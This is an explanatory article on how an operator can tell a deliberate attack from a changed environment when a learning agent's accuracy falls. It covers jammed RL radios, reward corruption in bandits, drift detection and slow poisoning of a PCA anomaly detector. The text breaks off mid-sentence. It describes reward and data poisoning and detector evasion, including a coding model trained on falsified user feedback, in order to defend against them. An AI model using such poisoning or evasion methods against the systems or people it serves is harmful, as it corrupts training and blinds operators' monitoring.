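# Telling an attack from a changed environment when a learning agent's performance drops

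## Why the cause of a performance drop matters

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions, observes the results, and adjusts how it chooses. Once an agent is deployed, people or other machines depend on those results. An agent that has worked well for a long time may suddenly start to fail. One possible reason is an attack, in which some party deliberately acts to make the agent fail. Another is that the world has changed since the agent was trained, without anyone intending harm. The two causes call for different remedies but look much the same, because in both cases the agent goes from getting most of its decisions right to getting most of them wrong.

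The operator is the person or automated system that watches the agent and decides how to respond to a drop in performance. The operator can see the drop but still needs to find its cause, which is difficult.

Agents of this kind are already in heavy use. Cursor's code editor has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor keeps training Tab on which suggestions users accept and reject, and releases new versions frequently throughout the day. Suppose rejections doubled one afternoon. Someone might be sending false rejections to spoil the training, or a popular programming library might have changed. Training on that afternoon's data would be sensible if the library had changed, but would damage the model if the rejections were false.

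Cursor's method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, a single number that is higher for better results. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls maximising that total the agent's "sole objective". The agent has no other standard of success, so anyone who can corrupt its rewards can influence what it learns.

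An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest will never find out that a neglected action has become better. So most agents also explore, occasionally trying other actions to gain information. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a tradeoff between actions that reliably earn the agent reward and actions it might learn from. In the simplest method, epsilon-greedy, the agent acts at random in a small fraction ε of its decisions and follows its policy in the rest.

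The operator needs to track the agent's performance over time. Accuracy, the share of the agent's recent decisions that succeeded, measures this over a moving window.

### A radio that picks a channel

*Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) simulates a radio that picks one of 16 channels at the start of each time slot and transmits on it. In any slot, two channels are good, meaning that a transmission gets through, and the other 14 fail. The good channels change in a fixed cyclic (round-robin) order. At the start of each slot, the pattern moves on with probability 0.95 and stays where it was with probability 0.05.

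Before this experiment, Shangxing Wang and two co-authors had trained an agent to choose channels and proposed a version that adapts when conditions vary over time, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Multichannel Access in Wireless Networks* (2018). The agent in the 2020 radio comes from *A Deep Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Multichannel Access* (2019), by Zhong, Lu and colleagues.

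The radio must learn the order in which the good channels move by observing only the one channel it chooses in each slot. In practice, as Zhong and colleagues explain, the receiver could report how strong the signal was compared with interference and noise. The simulation reduces this report to a reward of +1 for a good channel and −1 for a bad one. The agent records each slot as a row of 16 numbers, with the reward in the chosen channel's position and zeros, meaning "unknown", everywhere else. Its only input is the latest 16 rows, a grid of 256 cells of which 16 hold any information.

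Two neural networks work on that grid. The first, the actor, turns it into a score for each channel, and the radio picks the channel with the highest score. The second, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from the present situation onwards. After each slot the agent computes an error

δ = r + γV(new grid) − V(old grid)

where r is the reward just received, V is the critic's estimate, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means that the slot went better than the critic's estimate, and the update then raises the score of the chosen channel in that situation. A negative δ lowers it. Wang and colleagues trained the agent in this way for 500,000 slots before their experiments with defences began.

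With nobody interfering, the trained radio succeeded in about 95% of slots when it always followed its policy. With ε set to 0.1, so that one choice in ten was random, accuracy stayed above 85%. Random guessing would succeed in 2 slots out of 16, or 12.5%. These figures are consistent, since nine tenths of 95% plus one tenth of 12.5% is a little under 87%. The radio may not be able to do much better than 95%, because if successive good pairs share no channel, even a perfect copy of the rotation fails in the one slot in twenty when the pattern does not change.

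Exploration thus lowers the radio's accuracy by about eight points under normal conditions. Wang and colleagues explain that it also helps the radio adapt when the channel pattern changes. A smaller, practical consequence for operators is that normal accuracy depends on the exploration setting, ε, so 86% accuracy is healthy for one radio and a warning sign for another that differs only in ε.

### What each response does

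Suppose the radio's accuracy collapses. The good channels may have begun to rotate in a new order, or a second radio may have learned to predict the first one's choices and started jamming them. Either way, the grid fills up with −1s, and a channel gets the same −1 whether it was bad all along or was good until a jammer blocked it.

When the rotation has changed, the remedy is to retrain the agent, updating it on new data until its policy fits present conditions. Zhong and colleagues tested this on a larger version of the task, with 32 channels in eight groups of four. They trained agents on one pattern, then switched to another without signaling the change. Average reward fell suddenly below zero, which means that fewer than half of the choices were succeeding. It then rose as the agents kept learning. The actor-critic agents returned to their old level, but a competing design, the deep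 Q-network, settled somewhat below its old level, so retraining does not always restore full performance.

Retraining is a poor response to a jammer. When the radio picks a good channel and the jammer blocks it, the reward is −1, δ tends to be negative, and the update lowers the score of the correct choice. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem. In one experiment, they let the radio find out that a blocked channel had been good and gave it a reward of 0.5 instead of −1 so that its policy would not collapse.

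The remedy for an attack is a defence, which changes how the agent chooses so that its choices are harder to predict or exploit. If the rotation has changed instead, a defence has no opponent to confuse and may hinder the agent. When Wang and colleagues left one of their defences running through a change of pattern with no jammer present, accuracy recovered, but more slowly and more unevenly than it did for an agent with no defence.

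| True cause | Operator retrains the agent | Operator switches on a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Changed environment | Fits the cause. The policy comes to match the new conditions, though this takes time. | Misses the cause. There is no adversary to confuse, and the defence can slow the relearning. |
| Attack | Misses the cause. The agent may learn from the adversary's interference and give up good choices. | Fits the cause. Accuracy can improve while the adversary is still at work. |

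The choice in the table is often less deliberate than it looks. An agent that updates itself after every slot is always retraining, so an operator who does nothing has in effect already picked the middle column. Zhong and colleagues also had one of their agents reset its learning rate (the size of each update) to the high initial value whenever average reward turned negative, which helped it learn the new pattern faster. But this rule is based on the assumption that bad results mean the world has changed. Under a jammer, it would presumably have the agent make its largest updates just when its rewards were least trustworthy.

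How much the cause of a drop matters depends on how slow retraining is. Wang and colleagues argue for telling the causes apart on the grounds that retraining takes a long time. Initial training took 500,000 slots, but it started from nothing, and an agent that has already mastered one rotation may need fewer slots to learn the next. Zhong and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2020 experiment, described the recovery in their test as fairly quick.

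Later work on radios also gives reasons both for and against diagnosing the cause. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, report a transmitter that adjusts its power, channel and signal encoding, and adapts rapidly as the channels and the jammer's behaviour change. If every agent could do that, an operator could let it keep learning and would have little need to know the cause. But Zhang, Wu and Hu (2025), in *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*, say that learned channel access needs extensive training to cope with fast-changing jamming, and propose an agent that learns faster than the jammer does. A diagnosis is useful roughly to the extent that it prevents wasted training and lost transmissions, which could be a lot for a slow learner facing an adaptive opponent.

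### Causes outside the table

Some drops come from faults in the agent's own system rather than from an adversary or the outside world. The radio's receiver might develop a fault and report good channels as bad, or a software update might shift every channel number by one. Retraining could mask some of these faults, but the proper response is to find and repair them. The chapter on common failures in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) has separate headings for hidden simulator bugs, observation failures and deployment failures. A real case is Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which also learns from live user feedback. Monitoring turned up a problem in Composer's behaviour that came from its reward function, and the engineers steadied the behaviour by changing that function.

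Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort the possibilities into five groups by the part of the process that changes: the state in which an episode starts, how a state turns into an observation, how hardware and software carry out the policy, how the world moves from one state to the next, and how rewards arise. A new rotation of the channels changes how the world moves from one state to the next. A faulty receiver changes how a state turns into an observation, and if a policy misbehaves after a move to cheaper hardware, the change is in how the policy is carried out.

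That list does not include intent. Much of the literature counts attacks as a kind of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data an agent trained on and the data it now meets. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024), for example, treats manipulated images this way. This is reasonable for measuring how far performance falls, but an operator choosing a response needs the narrower category of environmental change, which covers only changes that nobody made to harm the agent.

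Tracing a performance drop to its source is still an open research problem, according to Wibowo and colleagues. In their example of why it is hard, an agent starts 70% of its runs on the left side of a room, and its camera correctly reports which side it is on. Later, the agent starts only 30% of its runs on the left, but the camera now mirrors the image. The camera reports "left" at the start of 70% of runs in both cases, so its reports alone don't reveal that two things have changed. The change can be detected once the agent moves, because its movements then appear reversed.

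An observation favours an attack over a changed environment only if it is more likely under an attack, and a sharp fall in the radio's accuracy may be about equally likely under both. The operator therefore needs observations that would favour one cause over the other. Waiting may provide some, if accuracy recovers differently in each case. The operator may get others from a probe, an action taken to learn the cause from the response it produces. Wang and colleagues proposed switching on a defence as a probe to see whether accuracy returned.

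## What makes a disturbance adversarial

A probe can separate an attack from a changed environment only if the two causes differ in something the probe can pick up. Finding that difference takes exact definitions. The usual starting point is the Markov decision process, a model of an agent's task with four parts:

- the states s that the world can be in
- the actions a that the agent can take
- the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s
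- the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s

In the radio's task, the state is the pair of channels that are currently good, and the actions are the 16 channels. The transition probabilities describe the rotation, which moves on or pauses regardless of what the radio does. Because the radio never sees the whole state, the model also needs observation probabilities, which link the state to what the radio observes. This makes the model a partially observable Markov decision process.

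An environmental change is a change in the transition probabilities, the rewards or the observation probabilities. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of research on agents that keep learning, represents such changes by making every part of the model a function of time. Wang and colleagues simulated a changed environment by shuffling the order of the 16 channels. This changed only the transition probabilities and left the actions and the reward rule the same.

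Adding an adversary to the model as a second decision-maker makes it a Markov game. The reward becomes r(s, a, b), where s is the state, a is the agent's action and b is the adversary's action. The transition probabilities may also depend on b. For the jammed radio, a is the channel the agent picks and b is the channel the jammer blocks, and the reward is +1 only if a is good and differs from b.

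The two descriptions are closer than they look. If the jammer chooses b with fixed probabilities π(b | s), averaging over its choices gives

r(s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · r(s, a, b)

and the left-hand side is the reward of an ordinary Markov decision process with no jammer in it. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point: other agents whose policies stay constant leave the first agent with a single-agent problem, and the rewards and transitions start to move only when those policies change. If the jammer reacts to where the radio has just been, adding the radio's recent choices to the state leads to the same result. So the presence of a second party can't be all that makes a disturbance adversarial.

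### Intent and responsiveness

The word "adversarial" usually covers two properties, intent to harm and responsiveness to the agent, and either can occur without the other.

In the model, intent to harm means that the second party's reward rises when the agent's falls. The jammer that Wang and colleagues trained nearly fits this definition. When the radio picks a good channel, the jammer gets +1 for blocking it and −1 for missing it, the exact opposite of the radio's reward. When the radio picks a bad channel, it fails whatever the jammer does, but the jammer still gets +0.5 for picking the same channel and −0.5 for picking another, which trains it to follow the radio to every channel.

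A disturbance is responsive if it depends on what the agent does. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines this precisely by writing the agent's loss in round t as a function f_t(x₁, …, x_t) of all its actions so far. An adversary is oblivious if f_t depends only on the current action x_t. An unrestricted adversary, which may use the whole history, is adaptive. Adversaries with a memory of m rounds fall between these two, because their losses depend on the current action and the m before it.

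| | Ignores the agent | Responds to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intends harm | A jammer that always transmits on the same channels | A jammer that learns to predict the radio |
| Intends no harm | Channels that begin to rotate in a new order | Another radio that learns to use the same channels |

Accuracy data cannot show which row of the table a disturbance belongs to. If two causes give every result the same probability after every possible history of actions and results, no analysis of the data can favour one over the other. The probabilities do not include a cause's purpose, so a jammer and a harmless rival can have exactly the same ones.

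The radio's results may be the same even when a jammer and a rival behave differently. If the radio moved to a bad channel on purpose, a jammer trained on the rewards above would tend to follow it, while a rival looking for working channels would stay away. The radio would get −1 either way, because the channel is bad. Measuring interference separately could reveal the difference, although a jammer rewarded only for blocking good channels would also stay away.

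Responsiveness is easier to detect, at least in principle. The radio could choose channels at random for a while and check whether a channel becomes less likely to work just after the radio has used it. A rotation that doesn't depend on the radio's choices would produce no such link. Choosing at random matters because a record of what happened cannot by itself show what would have happened if the radio had chosen differently.

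*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not adjust to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent. Watching the rock in one pipe can't show whether it would adjust, which is why the paper's method for identifying agents uses interventions.

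By the same definition, a trained policy that has stopped updating is generally not an agent, though the training process that produced it is. Wang's jammer alternates between the two because it stops updating while the radio's accuracy is below 30%. During that time, its frozen network can still react to recent observations but won't learn a new strategy. A test may therefore find the jammer more or less responsive depending on when the operator runs it.

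Some responsive adversaries can't be detected from a single run. Arora and colleagues construct one to prove that no algorithm can do well against every adaptive adversary. In their construction, the agent chooses an action y in round 1 with probability p. If it chooses y, every later loss is 1; otherwise, every later loss is 0. The agent loses about pT on average over T rounds, while playing any other single action throughout would have incurred no loss. But within each run, the losses are constant from round 2 onwards, whatever the agent does. Performance data can therefore reveal at most that an adversary is responsive, and only when the agent varies its behaviour and the reaction recurs.

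### Cases that blur the line

A jammer that transmits constantly on the same four channels is meant to do harm, but for the radio it is a permanent change in which channels work. Retraining is a suitable response because the radio learns to avoid those four channels and use the others when they are good. The operator may still want to find the transmitter, or expect its owner to try something cleverer later, but switching on a defence would help little. Similarly, in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments with a power-limited jammer, the radio was more accurate under a setting that made the jammer attack more often. They attributed this partly to the attack pattern being more predictable and so easier for the radio to learn.

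A rival radio, by contrast, responds to the first radio and may cause just as many failures, but it loses from collisions too. Since two channels are good in every slot, both radios could succeed by taking one each, whereas a jammer would gain nothing from sharing. Making the first radio harder to predict could prolong the collisions, because the rival would struggle to learn which channels to avoid. Retraining is better, but it is complicated because each radio's learning changes the other's problem.

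Fraud detection is harder to classify. Suppose a detector trained on last year's card fraud begins to miss cases because fraudsters have changed their methods. They may have switched because the detector was blocking the old methods, or because a new payment app offered easier ones. Only the first is a response to the detector, but in both cases the new transactions are real fraud that the detector has to learn to recognise, so retraining is right even though criminals caused the change. Retraining would be wrong if the fraudsters were falsifying the feedback, for instance by reporting honest purchases as fraudulent.

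Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, describes another way for an attacker to change the data. The attacker submits ordinary inputs to a fixed model until it makes a mistake, then repeats that input indefinitely. A model with a 2% error rate makes its first mistake after 50 attempts on average, so an attacker with 10,000 attempts can raise the error rate to about 99.5%. An operator comparing recent inputs with the training data would see a shift towards one kind of input, but the attacker chose that input because the model had already got it wrong. Goodfellow argues that defences against shifted data don't solve this problem, because the attacker needs only one mistake and these defences don't remove them all.

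An agent can also cause a change itself. If a navigation system sends every driver down the same quiet street, the street stops being quiet. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* calls such change active, and calls change that happens whatever the agent does passive. Arora and colleagues likewise note that a penalty for switching between actions fits their model as an adversary with a memory of one round. In these cases a test for responsiveness would correctly detect that the environment responds to the agent, though no adversary exists. A defence that made the routes less predictable might even improve performance by spreading the drivers out, and the operator could wrongly take the recovery as proof of an attack.

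Finally, an attack and a change may happen together, in which case it is a mistake to choose one explanation over the other. *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection* (2021) studies a simple version, in which the average of a series of measurements shifts and an attacker contaminates a share of the data. The attacker can create false change points or disguise real ones, and whether a method can detect a real change depends on the contaminated share. For example, an attacker who controls a tenth of the radio's recorded results can move its recorded accuracy by up to ten percentage points, enough to fake or hide a change of about that size.

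### Tampering with a fixed world, or a world that moves

Learning theorists have studied both kinds of disturbance, mostly in bandit problems, which are decision processes without states. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K options, called arms, and receives a reward. Theorists judge the learner by its regret, the gap between its total reward and that of some better course of action. Those who study tampering compare the learner with a different course of action than those who study changing environments.

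*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) assumes that each arm has a fixed reward distribution on values from 0 to 1. In each round, the learner sets the probability of picking each arm, and a reward is drawn for every arm from its distribution. An adversary who sees both may then alter the rewards before the learner draws an arm and receives its altered reward. The tampering in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, and C is the limit on total tampering over all rounds. Regret is the gap between the learner's total reward and that of the best single arm.

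Write gap(a) for the difference between the average clean reward of the best arm a* and that of arm a. The main theorem gives an algorithm that, with probability at least 1 − η, has regret of at most

O( Σ_{a ≠ a*} [ (K · C · log(KT/η) + log T) / gap(a) ] · log(KT/η) )

Here O(·) hides a constant factor. Without tampering, regret grows only with the square of log T. Tampering adds regret in proportion to C, which the algorithm doesn't need to know. Lykouris and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this linear rise if its regret without tampering is of order log(T)/gap. For every constant k > 0, there is a problem with tampering of order T^k on which such an algorithm's regret is of order T^k.

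Ordinary algorithms rely too heavily on early evidence. A standard method tries the arms in turn and permanently drops any arm whose average falls clearly below another's. An adversary can get the best arm dropped by corrupting on the order of log T early rounds. The new algorithm runs several copies of this method at different speeds and randomly picks one copy to act in each round. A slow copy acts in few rounds, so it is exposed to little of the tampering, and any arm it drops is also dropped from the faster copies.

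A learner could instead treat every reward as potentially chosen by an adversary, as older adversarial bandit algorithms do. But *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) notes that their guarantees are often much weaker than what a learner can achieve when rewards follow fixed distributions. Later work has also lowered the bounds on the loss from tampering. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), early bounds multiplied C by a term that grows with T, while the standard benchmark now adds C as a separate term.

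Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, assume that the environment itself changes. Before the first round, the environment fixes a reward function f_t for each round t, which gives every policy's expected reward in that round. In each round, the learner picks a policy and receives a noisy reward. Its dynamic regret is the total expected reward of using the best policy in each round, which may change from round to round, minus the total reward the learner received. L is one plus the number of times f_t changes, and Δ is the total size of those changes, where the size of a change is at least the largest shift in any policy's expected reward.

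Their method, MASTER, needs a base algorithm with regret of at most c₁√t + c₂ after t rounds in a still environment. The base algorithm must also keep an optimistic estimate of the reward available, one that does not fall below the best policy's true reward, and both properties must hold approximately under small changes. MASTER then guarantees with high probability, without knowing L or Δ, that dynamic regret is at most

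Õ( min{ (c₁ + c₂/c₁) · √(LT), (c₁^(2/3) + c₂ · c₁^(−4/3)) · Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + (c₁ + c₂/c₁) · √T } )

where Õ(·) also hides logarithmic factors. If L is small compared with T, the average loss per round approaches zero even though the best policy keeps changing.

MASTER runs copies of the base algorithm over long and short stretches of time. It restarts from scratch if a copy's rewards clearly exceed the optimistic estimates, since some policy must have improved, or if rewards fall far enough below those estimates. Neither check depends on why the rewards changed, so false feedback could trigger a restart as a real change would.

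Lykouris and colleagues describe a platform that recommends restaurants, where the ratings of the best one suddenly fall. Competitors may have posted fake reviews, or construction may have started next door. Both count as corruption in their model, so corruption doesn't require malice. Suppose restaurant A normally satisfies 80% of diners and restaurant B 60%, but for 200 out of 10,000 recommendations only 20% of A's ratings are good. If the platform's performance is compared with always recommending A, it should ignore the dip, but under dynamic regret, which compares it with the best choice at each step, it should switch to B and later switch back.

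The ratings look the same in both cases, but the better response depends on the diners' actual experience. If the reviews are fake, switching to B loses about 40 satisfied diners, because A would still please 80% of the 200 and B only 60%. If the noise is real, staying with A loses about 80, because A now pleases only 20% and B would please 60%.

How long a disturbance lasts also affects which description fits. Wei and Luo compare their result with later work on reinforcement learning in which an adversary corrupts a limited number of episodes. Each corrupted episode adds at most two changes, one when the corruption starts and one when it ends, so a few isolated corruptions amount to few changes. But a single permanent change halfway through would count as corruption in half of all episodes. The labels can also overlap. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026),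 which studies bandits that must respect limits, defines its "corruption level" by how much those limits move over time.

A radio under constant attack by a learning jammer fits neither theory well. If the jammer blocks the radio in most slots, C is close to T, and a regret bound proportional to C gives no useful guarantee. The guarantee for moving environments does not apply, because it requires reward functions fixed in advance, and the jammer's choices depend on the radio's.

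Ordinary regret compares what the agent earned with what another action would have earned if the adversary had still reacted to the actions the agent really took. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) finds that this comparison has no natural meaning against an adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues replace it with policy regret, which accounts for how the adversary would have reacted to the other action. Against an adversary with limited memory, they keep policy regret low by repeating each action for a block of rounds longer than that memory, so that for most of the block the agent sees what the action earns once the adversary has reacted to it.

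Tampering is easier to tell from a changed environment when rewards have a known structure. In a linear bandit, each action is a list of numbers, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. If the environment changes, the weights change, and the rewards of all actions shift together in a linear pattern. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) points out that an adversary can alter rewards in any pattern, so tampering is not just a special case of changing weights. A shift that no change in weights could produce would be evidence of tampering, if the linear model was right.

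Theorists have only recently begun to study both disturbances together in this setting. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) calls the combination "a genuinely different problem" and analyses a learner whose reward weights change while an adversary alters the feedback after seeing the chosen action. The learner has to know the tampering budget C in advance. An operator who doesn't yet know whether there is an attack could hardly supply that number.

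## What the drop alone can show

In May 2025, security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on protecting the data that AI systems use (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). They advise operators to monitor accuracy continuously, and say that a slow, gradual change is more likely to come from drift, while an abrupt, dramatic one is more likely to come from an attempt to compromise the model.

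The agencies reason that drift usually starts with small losses that grow if uncorrected, whereas attackers often want a large effect quickly. They describe this as a likelihood and give no figures for how often it holds. An operator who relies on it can mistake a sudden accident for an attack or a slow attack for drift.

### Sudden drops without an attacker

Drift can be sudden, as in one of the agencies' own examples, where a data feed switches from miles to kilometres and nobody adjusts the model. Suppose a delivery company's model predicts journey times from distances in miles. After the switch, a 10-mile trip is recorded as 16.1, which the model treats as miles, so it predicts a far longer journey. The error affects every trip from then on, so accuracy falls as abruptly as it would under an attack. Retraining on the new numbers would eventually work, but dividing them by 1.609 would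 fix the problem immediately.

The agencies give two more examples of drift. One is a company merger, which changes which employees use which data, and a security system may mistake the new pattern for a threat. This change can also be sudden, because mergers usually take effect on a fixed date. The other is a new type of malware that an antivirus product doesn't recognise. The agencies count this as drift even though people made the malware to do harm, perhaps with that product in mind. As with changing methods of card fraud, the model has to learn the new pattern whoever caused it.

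Even if a drop caused by an attack is much more likely to be sudden than one caused by an accident, most sudden drops may still be accidents, because attacks may be rare. Suppose that out of 1,000 drops, 100 are caused by attacks and 900 by accidents, and that 90% of the attacks and 30% of the accidents cause sudden drops. That makes 90 sudden drops from attacks and 270 from accidents, so the probability that a sudden drop is an attack is 90/360, or 25%, compared with 10% for drops in general. Suddenness is therefore evidence of an attack, but an operator who called every sudden drop an attack would be wrong three times out of four.

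### Attacks that proceed slowly

An attack can also be gradual. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags departures from it. The paper found that an attacker who tampers with the traffic beforehand can get the detector to accept a later attack as normal.

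Their data came from Abilene, a research network with 12 hubs. For each of 54 links, the data gave the average traffic in every five-minute interval, which makes 2,016 measurements per link per week. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. Because traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, four directions are enough to describe normal traffic closely. Let y be the list of 54 volumes at one moment, each measured from its average, and let P be the 54-by-4 matrix whose columns are the four directions. The part of y that the normal patterns leave unexplained is

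r = y − PPᵀy

and the detector raises an alarm when r is large.

Suppose the attacker wants to flood one destination with traffic in a denial-of-service attack. The flood adds volume to the links along one route, and since normal traffic rarely varies in that way, r is large. To avoid the alarm, the attacker takes over the hub where the route begins and spends the week before the attack sending junk traffic, called chaff, along the same route, in amounts that vary strongly from moment to moment. PCA finds the directions in which traffic varies most, so the directions it learns from that week tilt towards the attacker's route. When the flood comes, these directions account for much of it and r stays small.

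On clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. The more effective type of chaff, which depended on how busy the hub already was, doubled the miss rate by adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the route's links. Adding 10% raised the miss rate to 24%. These attacks took one week of preparation. In a slower version, which Rubinstein and colleagues call Boiling Frog, the attacker increased the traffic by 5% a week over three weeks and then had a 50% chance of getting the flood past the detector. The group's later paper, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, reports that this gradual approach needs much less chaff and takes only moderately longer.

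A rise of 5% a week could easily be mistaken for ordinary growth. An operator who followed the agencies' rule would call it drift and keep retraining the detector on recent traffic, but the attack works only because the detector retrains. The operator might not even see a drop, because a flood that the detector misses is never recorded as a failure. Accuracy is easy to measure for a radio, which gets feedback on each transmission, but for many detectors it depends on someone later discovering what they missed.

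Rubinstein and colleagues simulated their attacker, so their results show that slow attacks can work, but not how often real attackers use them. A detector's poor performance isn't evidence of poisoning, because detectors of this kind are hard to tune in practice. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues found this in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, where they analysed a week of traffic from Abilene and from a second network, Geant.

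Sometimes an attack works by causing drift. In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, Bhargava describes poisoning as injecting carefully crafted benign samples that lead to concept drift (a change in the pattern the model has to learn), after which the model classifies a real attack as benign. A drift detector would be right to raise an alarm in this case, but the operator still wouldn't know that an attacker had caused the drift.

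### Detecting a change without identifying its cause

The speed of a decline is one feature of the accuracy record. An operator might hope that a better statistical analysis of the same record would reveal the cause. A standard tool for finding changes is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running score of the evidence that the success rate has moved from a normal value p₀ to a lower value p₁. After decision t, the test computes

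ℓ_t = ln( probability of the result at rate p₁ / probability of the result at rate p₀ )

and updates the score by

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ℓ_t)

The test raises an alarm when S_t passes a chosen threshold. Because S_t never goes below zero, a long run of successes cannot build up a negative score that would delay detection of a later change.

Suppose the radio's accuracy falls from 95% to 14%, little better than random guessing. Each failure adds ln(0.86/0.05) = 2.85 to the score, because failures are about 17 times as likely at the lower accuracy. Each success changes it by ln(0.14/0.95) = −1.92. Two failures in a row bring the score to about 5.7, enough to trigger an alarm if the threshold is 5.

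That threshold is too low for most purposes. If a healthy radio's failures are independent of one another, it fails twice in a row about once every 420 slots, and each time the test raises a false alarm. With a threshold of 11, which takes at least four failures to reach, the test would detect a drop to 14% accuracy quickly and reliably. It would take about six slots to detect the drop, and a healthy radio would run for more than 100,000 slots between false alarms on average.

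Identifying the cause is a different problem, because the test uses only the list of successes and failures. To compare an attack with a changed environment, the operator would need a second score that adds

ln( probability of the result under an attack / probability of the result under a changed environment )

after each decision. If both causes leave the radio succeeding in 14% of slots, independently from slot to slot, the two probabilities are equal. Their ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the score never moves. An operator who thought an attack had a one in ten chance before the drop's results came in would still think so after a million slots.

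If the two accuracies differed only slightly, the operator could tell an attack from a changed environment, but slowly. Suppose accuracy falls to 14% under an attack and to 12.5% in a changed environment. If the radio is under attack, each slot adds about 0.001 to the second score on average. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of an attack takes a score of ln 20, or about 3, and therefore roughly 3,000 slots. By comparison, each slot after the drop adds about 2.2 on average to the score for detecting the drop. The operator would also have to know both accuracies in advance, which is unlikely for an attack or an environment nobody has seen before.

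These calculations treat the slots as independent. The order of successes and failures may contain more information, for instance if a jammer needs a few slots to adapt whenever the radio changes its behavior. If the order adds nothing, the operator has to measure something else.

### Adding a second measurement

Wireless network engineers met this problem long before the experiments with learning radios. For the 2005 paper *The Feasibility of Launching and Detecting Jamming Attacks in Wireless Networks*, Xu, Trappe and colleagues built four jammers out of small, low-power radios called motes. One constantly transmitted random bits, and another sent a constant stream of what looked like regular packets. The third alternated between jamming and sleeping. The last, a reactive jammer, stayed quiet until it detected a transmission and then interfered with it.

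They first looked for a single measurement that would reveal all four types of jammer. Average signal strength did not, because a constant jammer produced about the same average as a legitimate sender transmitting as fast as it could, and a reactive jammer produced an average close to that of ordinary traffic.

They also tested whether the time a radio waits for a channel to become free could reveal jamming. In a simulation of a network so busy that only about 74% of packets arrived, more than 99% of waits were under 60 milliseconds. A constant jammer can keep the channel busy for far longer than that, so a threshold of 60 milliseconds would reveal it. But a reactive jammer leaves the channel free until somebody transmits, and its victim's waiting times matched those on an empty channel.

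The packet delivery ratio, the share of packets that arrive, worked better. It is the network's version of accuracy. Under heavy congestion, with three other radios transmitting at their maximum rate, about 78% of packets still arrived. All four jammers could push the ratio close to zero from nearby, so in this case a simple threshold on the size of the drop alone could separate jamming from congestion.

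The delivery ratio could not distinguish jamming from a sender that had moved out of range or had a dead battery. Both can cause a sudden fall, and a dead battery brings delivery to exactly 0%. The agencies' rule would also treat this innocent cause as a likely attack.

Xu and colleagues solved this problem by checking whether the packet delivery ratio was consistent with the signal strength. If a sender has moved away or stopped transmitting, the receiver gets few packets and measures little signal. If a jammer is destroying packets, the receiver also gets few, but it measures a strong signal, part of which comes from the jammer.

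| Packets arriving | Signal strength | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most | High | Normal operation |
| Few or none | Low | The senders have failed, moved away or become blocked |
| Few or none | High | Jamming |

Their procedure starts with the highest delivery ratio among a radio's neighbours. If that is low, the radio samples the signal strength and compares it with values recorded earlier without interference. In the experiment, they classified a radio as jammed if its delivery ratio was below 65% and its signal strength was above the 99% confidence limits from the earlier measurements. All the results with jammers met both conditions and were clearly separate from the normal ones.

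The comparison can use location instead of signal strength. Each radio regularly announces its position, and a radio that receives few packets checks its distance from the neighbour whose packets get through most often. Packets from nearby neighbours should arrive, so a poor result at short range suggests jamming. Unlike the signal-strength version, this one would wrongly report a jammer if all the neighbours' batteries died, because their last known positions would still be close. Xu and colleagues set this possibility aside as extremely unlikely.

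Both checks work because the operator can use signal strength or distance to predict what delivery should have been without interference. Giustiniano, Lenders and colleagues based a more precise detector on the same idea in *Detection of Reactive Jamming in DSSS-based Wireless Networks* (2013). In the radios they used, the sender turns each group of four bits into a sequence of 32 short signals called chips. The receiver compares what arrives with the 16 possible sequences and picks the closest, so it can tolerate a few wrong chips.

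Every packet starts with a preamble, a known sequence repeated several times, so the receiver can count how many chips arrived wrong. A reactive jammer has to detect a packet before it can interfere. The one in these experiments needed at least 19 microseconds to react, and each sequence lasts 16, so the first sequence arrives before the jamming starts and its errors reflect only the natural quality of the link.

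From the average number of wrong chips in ten preamble sequences, the detector estimates the delivery ratio to expect without jamming. It then computes

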